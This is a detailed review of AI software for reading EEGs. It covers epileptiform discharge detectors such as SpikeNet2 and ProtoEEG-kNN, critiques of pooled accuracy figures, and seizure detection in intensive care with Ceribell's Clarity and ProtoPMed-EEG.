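Discharges take up very little of an EEG. The 60 recordings that Kural and colleagues collected total 72,000 seconds and contain 340 discharges, or roughly one every 200 seconds. The program must not flag anything in the rest of the recording, although artefacts and normal variants also produce pointed waves. Among the 30 patients without epilepsy, the researchers marked 58 wicket spikes or spiky background fluctuations and 12 spiky artefacts.

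Even a small error rate therefore produces many false marks. A 30-minute EEG contains 1,800 seconds, so a program that correctly classifies 99% of the seconds without a discharge still makes about 18 false marks. Tveit and colleagues gave a rate of 0.73 false detections a minute for earlier programs, which is about 22 in 30 minutes and more than 1,000 in a day. Kural's patients with epilepsy averaged 11 discharges each in 20 minutes. At 0.73 a minute, a program that found all 11 would also make about 15 false marks, so most of its marks would be wrong even in people who have epilepsy, and nearly all would be wrong in people who don't.

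Raising the program's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss real discharges. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the sensitivity at the same threshold.

### Training on false alarms

The first SpikeNet, from 2020, was trained on 9,571 EEGs and matched experts at judging selected waveforms, but its developers had not tested it on continuous recordings. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* describes its successor, SpikeNet2, for which they gathered 17,812 EEGs from 13,523 patients, nearly all at two Boston hospitals. About a third of the Boston recordings came from long-term monitoring or intensive care. Twenty-four experts from 18 institutions voted on 32,433 candidate events, each shown with 15 seconds of surrounding EEG. The team added about 709,000 events with less certain labels, including waves that resembled ones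 the experts had judged.

SpikeNet2 examines the EEG one second at a time in two montages, one comparing neighbouring electrodes and the other comparing each electrode with the average of them all. It is a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts around its blocks of layers. If a block receives *x* and computes *F*(*x*), the next block receives *x* + *F*(*x*). Each block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, and the error signal used in training can travel back through many layers without fading.

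The developers also used the focal loss, −(1 − *p*)^γ ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. This loss gives less weight to examples that the network already gets right with confidence, so training concentrates on doubtful cases rather than the many easy examples of background. With γ = 2, a common choice, an example that the network gets right with 90% confidence counts for a hundredth of its usual weight, and one at 50% counts for a quarter.

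To find more doubtful cases, the team used hard-negative mining. They ran an early version of the network over EEGs whose clinical reports mentioned no discharges, moving a one-second window forward by a quarter of a second at a time. If the report was right, any window that scored above 0.8 was a false alarm. The team labelled these windows as non-discharges, added them to the training data and retrained the network. They lowered the threshold in later rounds to catch less obvious errors, and after 11 rounds they had 52,836 hard negatives from 3,988 patients.

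Mining improved the area under the ROC curve on Boston test events from 0.888 to 0.973. To measure false alarms, the developers used the area under a modified curve, which plots sensitivity against false marks per hour of continuous EEG. Despite its newer design and additional data, the new network scored 0.967 on this measure before mining, worse than the original SpikeNet's 0.990. After mining, it scored 0.997.

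The method relies on the clinical reports being right. When a Boston reader had missed a discharge, mining trained the network to ignore similar waves, which is probably better than training it to over-read.

### From marks to a verdict on the recording

The team tested both models on 468 EEGs without reported discharges, which had been kept out of the training data. With the threshold set to find 90% of labelled discharges, SpikeNet2 averaged nine false marks an hour and the original SpikeNet averaged 52. In a 30-minute recording, that is four or five false marks instead of 26.

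A specialist can dismiss four or five false marks in seconds. But if false marks fell at random at that rate, only about 1% of normal half-hour recordings would have none (*e*^−4.5 ≈ 0.011). They probably cluster in noisy recordings, so more of the others have none, but calling every EEG with a mark abnormal would still produce far too many false positives.

A reader without specialist training could not reliably remove these false marks either. Practised players in the phone contest accepted harmless waveforms as discharges 18% of the time. If a reader accepted each false mark at that rate, independently of the others, they would report at least one false discharge in about 60% of normal half-hour EEGs with four or five false marks, and in more than 99% of those with 26. The waveforms that a good program marks wrongly may also be harder to judge than those in the contest.

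SpikeNet2 therefore has a separate step for classifying the whole recording. Both versions of SpikeNet run over the EEG, and each produces a series of probabilities. The program reduces each series to 79 statistics, such as its average, its highest value and the rate of marks at 51 different thresholds. A logistic regression then combines them:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

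Here *P* is the probability that the recording contains discharges, each *x* is one of the statistics and each *b* is its weight. A penalty during training pushes the weights of unhelpful statistics to zero. The developers fitted the weights on EEGs from 4,087 patients, 708 of whom had discharges. With this approach, a few borderline marks don't necessarily make the verdict positive, and a reader who doubts a positive verdict can check the marks that led to it.

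### Results against experts and other programs

The developers froze the program, then tested it on one dataset from Boston and two from elsewhere. The last two columns give the area under the ROC curve.

| Test material | Reference standard | SpikeNet2 | Other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single events, Boston | At least six of eight experts | 0.973 | Original SpikeNet: 0.760 |
| Single events, Human Epilepsy Project | At least two of three experts | 0.942 | Original SpikeNet: 0.979 |
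| 1,000 whole EEGs, Boston | Clinical report | 0.958 | none |
| Whole EEGs, Human Epilepsy Project | Expert consensus | 0.888 | none |
| 65 whole EEGs from SCORE-AI's first test | At least 75% of experts, or none | 0.995 | SCORE-AI: 0.997 |

The original SpikeNet did better than SpikeNet2 on single events from the Human Epilepsy Project, a study of adults with newly diagnosed focal epilepsy. The developers take this as a sign that the two versions pick up different information, so the recording-level step uses both. The choice of test events may also explain the result, because the negative examples were random stretches that no expert had marked. Few of them would have resembled discharges, so SpikeNet2's main advantage, rejecting look-alikes, would have helped little.

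The Boston test events were also unlike a real recording. The paper reports that SpikeNet2 scored 0.995 for area under the precision-recall curve, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The original SpikeNet scored 0.929 despite its mediocre ROC area, which is likely only if most of the test events were real discharges. In an ordinary EEG, almost none of the seconds contain a discharge, so the count of nine false marks an hour is a much better guide to everyday use.

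The near-perfect result on SCORE-AI's recordings comes from an easier version of that test. The developers kept the 25 EEGs in which at least three-quarters of the experts saw discharges and the 40 in which none did, and dropped the other 35, which are the ones a doctor would most want help with.

SpikeNet2 performed about as well as a typical expert, but the comparison is imprecise. On single events, 44% of the experts (confidence interval 25% to 75%) did better than the program, finding more discharges than it would at the same false-alarm rate. On whole recordings, 32% did better (confidence interval 0% to 79%), so SpikeNet2 could be better than nearly every expert or worse than most of them.

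Other recent detectors have similar false-alarm rates. Ma and colleagues describe a program that also uses video of the patient to recognise movement artefacts. In a prospective test on 149 patients at three centres, it made 0.16 to 0.31 false marks a minute at 80% sensitivity, or five to nine in half an hour. A Dutch network reached 82.5% sensitivity with fewer than 0.2 false marks a minute, according to Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*. SpikeNet2 made 0.15 a minute at a higher sensitivity, but its developers counted false marks only in recordings without reported discharges, so it is uncertain how the three detectors rank.

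None of SpikeNet2's tests used a confirmed diagnosis as the reference standard. They show that the program agrees with experts, but not how often it would report discharges in people whose attacks turn out to be fainting. The program also does not assess seizures or background activity, and only 3% of the Boston patients were Asian. Because its code and data are freely available, an independent team could test the program against confirmed diagnoses without the developers' help.

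### Experts who check only the marks

One way to use an imperfect detector is to have people review what it finds. In 2022 Kural and colleagues tested this hybrid approach on their 60 routine EEGs, using encevis, Persyst and the original SpikeNet. Each program grouped its detections into clusters of similar waves, so a reader could accept or reject a whole cluster at once. Three experienced clinical neurophysiologists applied the IFCN's six criteria to the clusters without reading the rest of the recording. They also read every EEG in the ordinary way, with at least two months between sessions.

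| Method | Patients with epilepsy flagged, of 30 | Patients without epilepsy cleared, of 30 | Average time per EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read the whole EEG | 28 | 22 | 160 seconds |
| Experts check encevis's marks | 28 | 28 | 118 seconds |
| Experts check Persyst's marks | 23 | 29 | 59 seconds |
| Experts check SpikeNet's marks | 17 | 29 | 14 seconds |

Expert review of the programs' marks greatly improved specificity. Without it, Persyst had correctly classified one of the 30 patients without epilepsy as negative, encevis five and SpikeNet 19. More surprisingly, the experts also classified more of these patients as negative when they saw only the marks than when they read the whole EEG.

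Kural and colleagues credit that second gain to the criteria, which the experts had to apply to the marks but not in their ordinary reading. The explanation is plausible, but *Utility of the IFCN criteria* found that the criteria may not significantly improve experts' agreement or performance. Kural and colleagues didn't have experts apply the criteria to whole recordings without software, so they can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the marks. If the criteria produced most of the gain, a hospital could get much of the benefit by giving its experts a checklist, without using the software.

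Sensitivity fell for two reasons. The original SpikeNet missed ten of the 30 patients with epilepsy, and the experts could not recover them because they never saw the unmarked discharges. Persyst flagged all 30, but the experts rejected its marks in seven. Fixing the first problem requires a more sensitive program, and fixing the second requires a better display or less strict readers. SpikeNet's display also lacked voltage maps and the lowest temporal electrodes, which may have led the experts to reject real discharges.

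A reader who checks only the program's marks will also overlook slowing over a tumour, or a seizure that the program was not designed to detect.

Hybrid reading saves only a modest amount of time on a routine EEG. The experts needed less than three minutes for a whole recording, so even the fastest hybrid saved them less than two and a half minutes. A specialist who reads four routine EEGs a week would save less than ten minutes a week, though slower readers might save more.

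Automated detection saves much more time on long recordings. *Ultrafast review of ambulatory EEGs with deep learning* tested a network on 100 EEGs that patients had worn for an average of 20.6 hours. An expert who looked only at the flagged two-second stretches identified 39 of the 42 recordings with discharges and spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each recording. Ma and colleagues report 7.1 candidates an hour, or about 146 per recording, so the expert reviewed about one a second. A missed discharge also matters less in a day-long recording, because discharges usually recur and the program has to catch only one, while a 20-minute EEG may contain only one or two. However, the study tested only one expert at one centre.

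All of these readers were specialists. Kural and colleagues cite evidence that trainees learn the IFCN criteria easily and read more accurately with them, so general neurologists may be able to check marks too. But the experts in their own study each had more than ten years' experience, and the hybrid's specificity came entirely from those experts rejecting false marks.

### Showing similar examples

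Most detectors give a probability without a reason, which is little help to a reader who is unsure about a wave. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoEEG-kNN, which supports its answer with similar waves that experts have already judged.

The program compares a one-second sample with 12,411 samples in its training data, none from the same patient. For each channel, it compares features learned by a neural network, along with the signal's range, variance and frequency content. It gives more weight to channels that the original SpikeNet, shown each channel alone, rates as more likely to contain a discharge. The program then finds the ten most similar samples, takes the share of eight specialists who called each one epileptiform, and outputs the average of those shares. An EEG reader can look at the ten samples and judge whether they resemble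 the new one.

This openness did not reduce accuracy. ProtoEEG-kNN classified 81% of held-out samples correctly and the original SpikeNet 77%, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.876 and 0.844. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with SpikeNet2 or test it on patients from elsewhere. Removing the channel weights and the comparisons of range, variance and frequency made almost no difference to accuracy, so the case for including them depends on whether they produce more convincing matches.

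In one study, five physicians (four board-certified neurologists and one EEG fellow) ranked four possible matches for each of 100 samples by similarity, without knowing where the matches came from. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first 47% of the time, a simpler nearest-neighbour program's match 37%, a random sample with the same label 10%, and a related network's match 5%.

The physicians judged resemblance but did not read EEGs or make diagnoses. All 100 samples were also clear discharges, each accepted by at least six of the eight specialists. The examples would matter most when the program is wrong, for instance when it misclassifies a wicket spike as a discharge. Seeing ten similar waves on which the specialists had disagreed might lead the reader to doubt the answer, but seeing ten convincing discharges might make the reader more likely to accept it. To find out which happens more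 often, researchers could give general neurologists right and wrong answers from the program, with and without the examples, and count how many wrong ones they accept.

### Why the pooled accuracy figures are too high

Some published accuracy figures for EEG software are much higher than these, but they are for detecting seizures, a different task from marking the brief discharges between them. *Epileptic Seizure Detection Using Machine Learning* (Bai, Litscher and Li, 2025) pooled results from 93 datasets and obtained a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.97 and an area under the curve of 0.99. These estimates are probably too high even for seizure detection.

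Every study in the analysis used recordings from public databases, and none tested its program on outside data. Many used the same recordings, since 35 studies used one database and 26 used another. Bai and colleagues treated several results from one study as independent, which makes the pooled estimates look more certain than they are. They acknowledge that relying on internal validation may overstate accuracy.

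Zahran and colleagues also warn of possible leakage between patients. In 28 of the studies, researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. This works well if each patient's data stay in one part. If researchers first cut the recordings into short windows and shuffle them, nearly every patient ends up in both the training and the test data. The program can then score well by recognising a patient's usual background or a noisy electrode, which won't help with a new patient. It is unclear how many of the 28 studies did this, but Ma and colleagues describe a discharge detector whose developers randomly divided overlapping one-second segments from just 11 patients.

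Balanced test sets, in which half the windows contain discharges, also make a detector's marks look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector classified one-second windows with the pooled sensitivity and specificity. In a balanced test, 97% of its marks would be correct. If only one window in 200 contained a discharge, as in Kural's recordings, about 14% would be correct, and a half-hour EEG would have around 54 false marks. Balanced test sets may also contain unusually clean background, which would raise the measured specificity.

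*Virtual iEEG from Scalp EEG* (2026) gives a real example from a study of 18 patients that looked for deep discharges the eye cannot see in scalp EEG. The detector did better on balanced segments than on continuous recordings, where it found fewer than half of even the most certain discharges and made 3.6 false marks a minute.

Studies also differ in whether they score windows, events or whole recordings, so an average across them has no clear unit. The same error can look trivial or serious depending on the choice. Kural and colleagues give the example of a 20-minute EEG without discharges, cut into 600 two-second segments. A program that marks one segment has a specificity of 99.8% when scored by segment, but it has misclassified the recording. Scoring events requires further decisions, such as how close a mark must be to the expert's and whether one mark may count for two neighbouring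 discharges.

The studies' results differed too much for their average to mean much. Bai and colleagues found that I², a measure of heterogeneity, was 99.96% for sensitivity, so chance accounts for almost none of the variation. For datasets other than the four they analysed separately, sensitivity was only 0.92 and specificity 0.93, though with wide margins of error.

Detection programs score lower on harder tests. Ma and colleagues cite a program that detects discharges recorded inside the skull. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.95 on its developers' data to 0.71 on outside data.

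## Automated EEG reading in emergency and intensive care

A late EEG reading can do the most harm to critically ill patients, whom SCORE-AI's developers left out. A routine EEG can usually wait a day or two, but doctors in an emergency department or intensive care unit need to know whether the patient is having a seizure now. A long seizure can injure the brain, and the drugs used to stop it can also stop the patient's breathing. Hospitals can already buy EEG headbands with software that raises an alarm for prolonged seizures. The alarm is a good reason to call an expert but, without other evidence, only weak support for sedating the patient.

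### Seizures without visible signs

Many seizures in critically ill people cause no convulsions. The patient may only seem confused or fail to wake up, which an infection, a stroke or a sedative could also cause. Doctors call prolonged seizure activity of this kind nonconvulsive status epilepticus. It can also follow a convulsion, when the first drugs stop the shaking but not the seizure in the brain. Without an EEG, doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is having a nonconvulsive seizure.

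Estimates of how common such seizures are depend on which patients doctors test. *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, a review by Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 8% to 48% among emergency patients who had an EEG for an unexplained change in mental state. *Implementation and impact of a point of care electroencephalography platform* reports that about 3.3% of all critically ill patients have seizures of any kind.

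Guidelines advise starting continuous EEG within an hour of suspecting a nonconvulsive seizure, as Taran, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) note in *Educational initiatives and implementation of electroencephalography into the acute care environment*. Hospitals are often much slower. *Implementation and impact of a point of care electroencephalography platform* cites a delay of 3.5 hours in intensive care at one large American centre. In a separate study of 286 emergency EEGs, the average time from request to formal report was 1.13 days.

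Someone then has to keep reading the EEG, which fills 8,640 ten-second screens a day. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, four certified reviewers used a program called Neurotrend to review 76 six-hour recordings, with a limit of about five minutes per recording. They averaged 3.3 minutes and found 87% of the unequivocal seizure patterns. At that speed, a reader could review a full day's EEG from ten patients in a little over two hours. But if the reader does this in the morning, a seizure that began at 2 a.m. may have gone untreated for hours.

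### Which hospitals can provide an EEG

Suen, Wood and colleagues (2023) provide the best figure for access to EEG in the United States in *Hospital EEG Capability and Associations With Interhospital Transfer in Status Epilepticus*. They counted a hospital as capable of EEG if a national sample of discharge records showed that at least one seizure patient had an EEG there that year. In 2018, 1,241 of 4,550 hospitals (27%) met this definition. The rate was 41% among urban hospitals but only 3.2% among rural ones.

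The 27% is a rough estimate. When Suen and colleagues checked their method against more detailed revenue codes, it identified 70% of the hospitals with EEG and wrongly included 17% of those without it. Correcting only for the missed hospitals would raise the figure to 39%, while correcting for both errors would lower it to 19%. The second correction cannot be right for rural hospitals, because the method counted far fewer than 17% of them as having EEG. The sample also contained only a fifth of discharges, so a small hospital that performs a few EEGs a year could easily appear to perform none.

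Most patients with status epilepticus (62%) went straight to a hospital with EEG. Those who first went to a hospital without it were 22% more likely to be transferred, after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals.

Some hospitals that have EEG may not offer it at night. The community hospital in *Improved access to rapid electroencephalography* had no EEG after hours until it introduced EEG headbands. Its staff then made 118 headband recordings, 81 of them after hours. Ten of the 118 showed seizures, and nine of those ten were made after hours.

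Vendors quote larger figures. In Dina (2026), *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m*, the wearable monitor maker Epitel estimates that 9.2 million Americans have seizures each year and that 40% lack access to EEG. Epitel has a commercial interest in these estimates, and its product is mainly for people at home.

Germany seems better supplied. Most of the intensive care units that answered the *IGNITE Status Epilepticus Survey* could use continuous EEG, and 52 of 69 participants said they did not transfer patients whose status epilepticus resisted treatment. However, nearly half of the responding departments used a unit specialised in neurology or neurosurgery, so ordinary hospitals are probably less well supplied than the survey suggests.

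### Technologists as first readers

In hospitals that do run continuous EEG, a technologist often looks at it first. In a survey of 151 American institutions, technologists reviewed all continuous recordings at 26% of them and half of the recordings at another 56%. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021) cite this survey in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, which tests how well technologists read EEG.

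Eight technologists in Frankfurt filled in a form at the bedside while recording 1,528 routine 20-minute EEGs. Five certified neurophysiologists later read the recordings without seeing the technologists' answers.

| Finding | Recordings with it, by neurophysiologist | Found by technologist | Technologist's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status epilepticus | 44 | 26 | 28 |
| Seizures | 33 | 13 | 24 |
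| Epileptiform discharges | 344 | 272 | 265 |

A technologist's report of no seizure activity is less reassuring than Beuchat and colleagues conclude. Such reports were right 99% of the time, but status epilepticus was so rare that a technologist who never reported it would have been right 97% of the time, and the technologists in the study missed 18 of the 44 cases. Thirteen of the missed cases were among the 287 patients who cooperated poorly, a group that probably included many of the most seriously ill. The technologists also wrongly reported status epilepticus in 8% of recordings from intubated patients, compared with 1.3% of recordings from other patients.

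The comparison is somewhat unfair to the technologists, who had to judge the EEG while recording it. Neurophysiologists also disagree with one another, so some of the 18 misses may not have been status epilepticus. Beuchat and colleagues sensibly advise having a neurophysiologist review the EEG before anyone acts on a technologist's positive finding. A negative finding also deserves a second look if the doctors still suspect a seizure.

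### A headband and an estimate of seizure burden

Rapid EEG does not require a technologist. The best-studied system, made by the American company Ceribell, has a disposable headband with ten electrodes that connects to a pocket-sized recorder. A nurse or doctor can apply it in about five minutes, and a specialist elsewhere can view the eight channels online. In a study of 34 patients that Luo and colleagues describe, ambulance crews needed a median of 2.5 minutes to apply the headband, and 94% of the recordings were good enough to interpret.

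Ceribell's program, Clarity, estimates the seizure burden, which is the share of the last five minutes that contained seizure activity, and updates the estimate every ten seconds. A burden of 10% means 30 seconds of seizure activity, and 90% means four and a half minutes. Neither meets the ACNS definition of status epilepticus, which requires ten continuous minutes of seizure activity or a total of 12 minutes in an hour. A separate part of the program checks for status epilepticus.

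The hospital has to choose the seizure burden at which an alarm sounds. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, which describes the program's development and its test on 353 patients, reports that the program detected all cases of status epilepticus and 88% of seizures of any length. Luo and colleagues give a specificity of only 60% for an alarm at 10% burden. Raising the threshold to 90% increased specificity to as much as 93%. The developers consider the program reliable when seizure activity is nearly continuous or when the EEG is normal or merely slow, but considerably less reliable in between.

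AccuRASE tested the program at Yale New Haven Hospital and two affiliated hospitals. Three reviewers independently read consecutive recordings, and the reading that at least two agreed on was the reference standard. The program had 86% sensitivity and 79% specificity for identifying patients with a burden above 10% in the first two hours. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) suggests that hospitals with few resources could use the program for screening without expert review.

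The reliability of an automated seizure alarm depends on how common seizures are among the patients tested. Luo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies of various programs, which found a pooled sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 83% for nonconvulsive seizures. At those rates, 79% of alarms would be correct if 40% of the patients tested had seizures, but only 23% would be correct if 5% had them.

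### What ten electrodes miss

Accuracy figures like these mostly come from comparing a program with experts who read the same recording, so they leave out seizures that the electrodes didn't pick up. Ceribell's headband runs around the head and has no electrodes on top, so it may miss a small seizure there. Luo and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found a sensitivity of about 75% for EEGs with eight to ten electrodes, and another, of emergency patients, that found 69% (confidence interval 55% to 80%).

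If the headband picks up 75% of seizures and the software recognises 95% of those, together they would find 71%. With a specificity of 83%, a negative result would lower a patient's chance of a seizure from 5% to about 2%, which is reassuring. For a patient who started at 40%, the chance would still be 19%, and the doctors should arrange a full EEG.

*Comparing Seizures Captured by Rapid Response EEG and Conventional EEG Recordings* describes 19 patients who had seizures on the headband, on conventional EEG or on both. Only nine had seizures on both. However, the headband usually went on first. In one patient it went on after 2.5 hours and the conventional EEG after 9.4. Seizures can start or stop in that time, so the difference in electrodes may not explain the discrepancies in all ten other patients.

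### DECIDE and the evidence on outcomes

The DECIDE study tested whether Ceribell's headband improves doctors' judgment. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* reports that physicians at five American academic hospitals assessed 164 critically ill patients for possible nonconvulsive status epilepticus, first on clinical signs alone and then with the headband. The median time to start an EEG was 5 minutes with the headband and 239 minutes with conventional equipment. The doctors' sensitivity for seizures rose from 77.8% to 100% and their specificity from 63.9% to 89%.

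These percentages are consistent with nine patients having seizures and 155 not having them. On those numbers, the doctors would have recognised seven of the nine seizures before using the headband and all nine with it, and the number of patients they wrongly suspected of having seizures would have fallen from 56 to 17. Most of the benefit therefore went to people who were not having a seizure. Doctors changed their treatment plans for 33 of the 164 patients. They listened to the EEG through a function that converts it into sound and did not use Clarity, so the study is not evidence for AI.

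Other studies also suggest that rapid EEG spares patients unnecessary drugs. The meta-analysis that Luo and colleagues cite found that, in four cohorts with 298 patients, rapid EEG reduced the risk of receiving unneeded antiseizure drugs by 26 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 50 points. The data also do not show how much of the reduction came from the software and how much from getting an EEG sooner.

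There is little evidence that rapid EEG or AI monitoring helps patients recover better. In one analysis, patients given an EEG headband spent a median of 3.9 days in intensive care, compared with 8.0 for the others, but doctors had not assigned the device at random, and mortality was similar. Luo and colleagues found no completed randomised trial in which rapid EEG or AI monitoring improved survival, brain function or later seizure control. Randomised trials are feasible, however. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) reports one, run at several centres, of a program that recognises seizures in newborns.

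The financial case is also thin. One community hospital paid $119,700 a year for its system and gained $13,936 for each transfer it avoided, so it needed to avoid nine a year to cover the cost. It estimated that it avoided 10.8 a year. If that estimate was a fifth too high, the hospital roughly broke even.

Ceribell made the headband used in DECIDE and in most of the other studies that Luo and colleagues list, so the results may not apply to other designs.

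### Status epilepticus when experts disagree

Experts disagree about the EEGs of critically ill patients, just as they do about routine EEGs. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) examined what this disagreement means for software. Some of the team work for Ceribell, which supplied the recordings and owns the experts' reviews.

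The researchers collected 604 headband recordings from three hospital systems. Five experts read all of them, and two more read 382. All seven had completed a fellowship and had at least a year's experience since, and none saw any clinical information. A recording counted as status epilepticus if more than half of its readers thought it met the ACNS definition. Only eight recordings (1.3%) qualified.

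Even those eight cases were doubtful. Only four had the support of more than 60% of their readers, so the other four depended on a single vote. When the researchers instead used panels of three experts and required two votes, the number of cases ranged from 4 to 18 depending on who sat on the panel. AccuRASE and many other studies use three-expert panels.

Clarity did much better on recordings about which the experts agreed. The last row of the table follows by subtraction from the other two.

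| Recordings | Status epilepticus, by majority | Found by Clarity | Clarity's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 604 | 8 | 7 | 36 of 596 |
| 582 on which at least 80% of experts agreed | 2 | 2 | 28 of 580 |
| The other 22 | 6 | 5 | 8 of 16 |

Among the disputed recordings, the program raised an alarm in half of those that most experts had judged not to show status epilepticus. It is impossible to say whether these alarms were false, because nobody followed up the patients. In the other 582 recordings, the program raised false alarms in about 5% of those without status epilepticus, even though the experts had found these easy to rule out.

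Individual experts were less consistent than Clarity. One found only one of the eight cases and raised no false alarms, while another found all eight but reported status epilepticus in 14% of the other recordings. Measured against panels of three experts, Clarity had a median sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 94%, compared with 50% and 98% for the experts outside the panel. The p-values below 0.001 deserve little weight because all 5,000 resamples draw on the same five readers and the same few cases. Detecting seven of eight cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

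Only 7 of Clarity's 43 alarms (16%) were for status epilepticus. Alsherbini and colleagues argue that nearly all the others were still useful, because only two of those recordings lacked any meaningful abnormality. Three contained short seizures and 17 had patterns that carry a high risk of seizures, so a neurologist would want to see them. But 13 showed only marked slowing, which is common in very ill patients and is no reason to give antiseizure drugs, so they were false alarms for a doctor deciding whether to treat status epilepticus.

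### Eight clinicians with an interpretable program

Much of the disagreement concerns patterns on what neurologists call the ictal–interictal continuum, which lies between definite seizures and activity that is clearly not a seizure. One example is a discharge that appears on both sides of the head once or twice a second without evolving. Giving an antiseizure drug may not show whether such a pattern is a seizure. According to *Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns and Seizures in Hypoxic–Ischemic Encephalopathy*, the response counts as evidence of a seizure only if the patient becomes more alert and the EEG improves, and doctors can rarely judge a change in alertness in someone who is comatose after the brain has lost oxygen.

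Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built ProtoPMed-EEG, a program that classifies such patterns. Their paper, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, tests whether the program helps people classify them. It sorts EEG samples into six categories: seizures, four repeating patterns (periodic discharges or rhythmic delta waves, each on one side of the head or both), and "other".

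The team had 50,697 samples, each 50 seconds long, from 2,711 intensive care patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, labeled by 124 raters. The abstract describes all the samples as training data, but the team used 35,740 for testing, which would leave about 15,000 for training.

A neural network first converts each sample into a list of 1,275 numbers, *f*. The program compares this list with those of 45 prototypes, which are real EEG samples with votes from at least 20 raters. Each of the six categories has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of categories has one that falls between the two. The similarity between a sample and a prototype *p* is

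*s* = 64 × (*f* · *p*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*p*‖)

This equals 64 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A strong similarity raises the score of each category the prototype belongs to and lowers the scores of the other categories. The program then turns the total scores into probabilities. Like ProtoEEG-kNN, the program can therefore show the user the EEGs on which it based its answer.

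The program was less reliable on seizures than on the four repeating patterns, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 compared with 0.92 to 0.96. The area under its precision-recall curve for seizures was 0.25, which means that, averaged over different thresholds, about three-quarters of the samples it flagged as seizures were not seizures.

The team invited 13 people to the user study, and eight finished. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, among them dermatology, but no EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the program's probabilities and a similar example on screen and once without. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Guessing among the six categories would give about 17%.

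| Participant | Background | Without help | With help | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not a doctor | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Not a doctor | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Not stated | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| 4 | Doctor | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 5 | Doctor | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 6 | Doctor | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | Doctor | 56% | 67% | 11 |
| 8 | Doctor | 52% | 79% | 27 |

The participant who gained the most was not a doctor, and the one who gained the least had the best starting score. Eight people are too few to show that the program helps beginners most, and not all of them fit that pattern. Participant 6 gained little despite a low starting score, and participant 8 gained a lot despite a high one.

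The overall improvement is probably real. Practice does not explain it, because the three people who had help in the first session still gained an average of 20 points, compared with 27 for the five who had help in the second. Barnett and colleagues report a significant improvement for every participant, but they used one-sided tests. With the usual two-sided test, participant 7's p-value would be about 0.09.

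The study is weaker evidence about care in a hospital. The researchers chose samples on which experts largely agreed, but the hard cases in intensive care are the ones on which experts differ. They also included equal numbers from each category, whereas 60% of samples in a second Boston hospital were "other". An average over six categories also gives a mix-up between two periodic patterns the same weight as a missed seizure.

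The study also doesn't show that the examples helped, because participants saw the program's probabilities at the same time. Anyone who copied the most likely answer might have scored as well or better. As with ProtoEEG-kNN, how often users accept a wrong answer also matters, because a nurse who follows a mistaken "seizure" reading could lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Children's EEGs in Essen

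Poggi (2026) took on a simpler task, training two kinds of program to classify children's EEGs from the University Hospital in Essen as normal or abnormal. One was a deep-learning model that took as input images made from the EEG signal. The other used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The deep-learning model had a sensitivity of 78.3% and a specificity of 89.6%, compared with 65.2% and 93% for gradient boosting. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 184 recordings, 69 of them abnormal. If those counts are right, the deep-learning model detected 54 of the abnormal recordings with 12 false alarms, and gradient boosting detected 45 with 8 false alarms.

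Poggi presents the work partly as an answer to the shortage of timely EEG readers in intensive care. The program missed 15 of 69 abnormal recordings, which is too many if it decides which EEGs an expert will see. An "abnormal" result would also be of limited use in intensive care, because sedatives and severe illness make many EEGs abnormal without any seizure. The results come from one hospital, so the program would need testing elsewhere, with separate results for each age group because children's EEGs change so much with age.

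### Missed seizures and needless sedation

A missed seizure can be very harmful. Benzodiazepines, the sedatives doctors use first, work best within minutes, and delay makes status epilepticus harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues cite studies linking each further hour of seizures to a higher risk of disability or death. The link may partly arise because the worst brain injuries cause both long seizures and poor recovery. In a trial that Luo and colleagues describe, continuous EEG with remote reading detected more nonconvulsive seizures than routine EEG, but mortality and patients' later functioning did not differ significantly.

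Needless treatment also carries risks. Sedatives can depress breathing and lower blood pressure, and a patient who can't breathe adequately needs a ventilator and an intensive care bed. The risk is greatest if doctors escalate to an anaesthetic coma, keeping the patient unconscious for as long as it takes to suppress the seizures.

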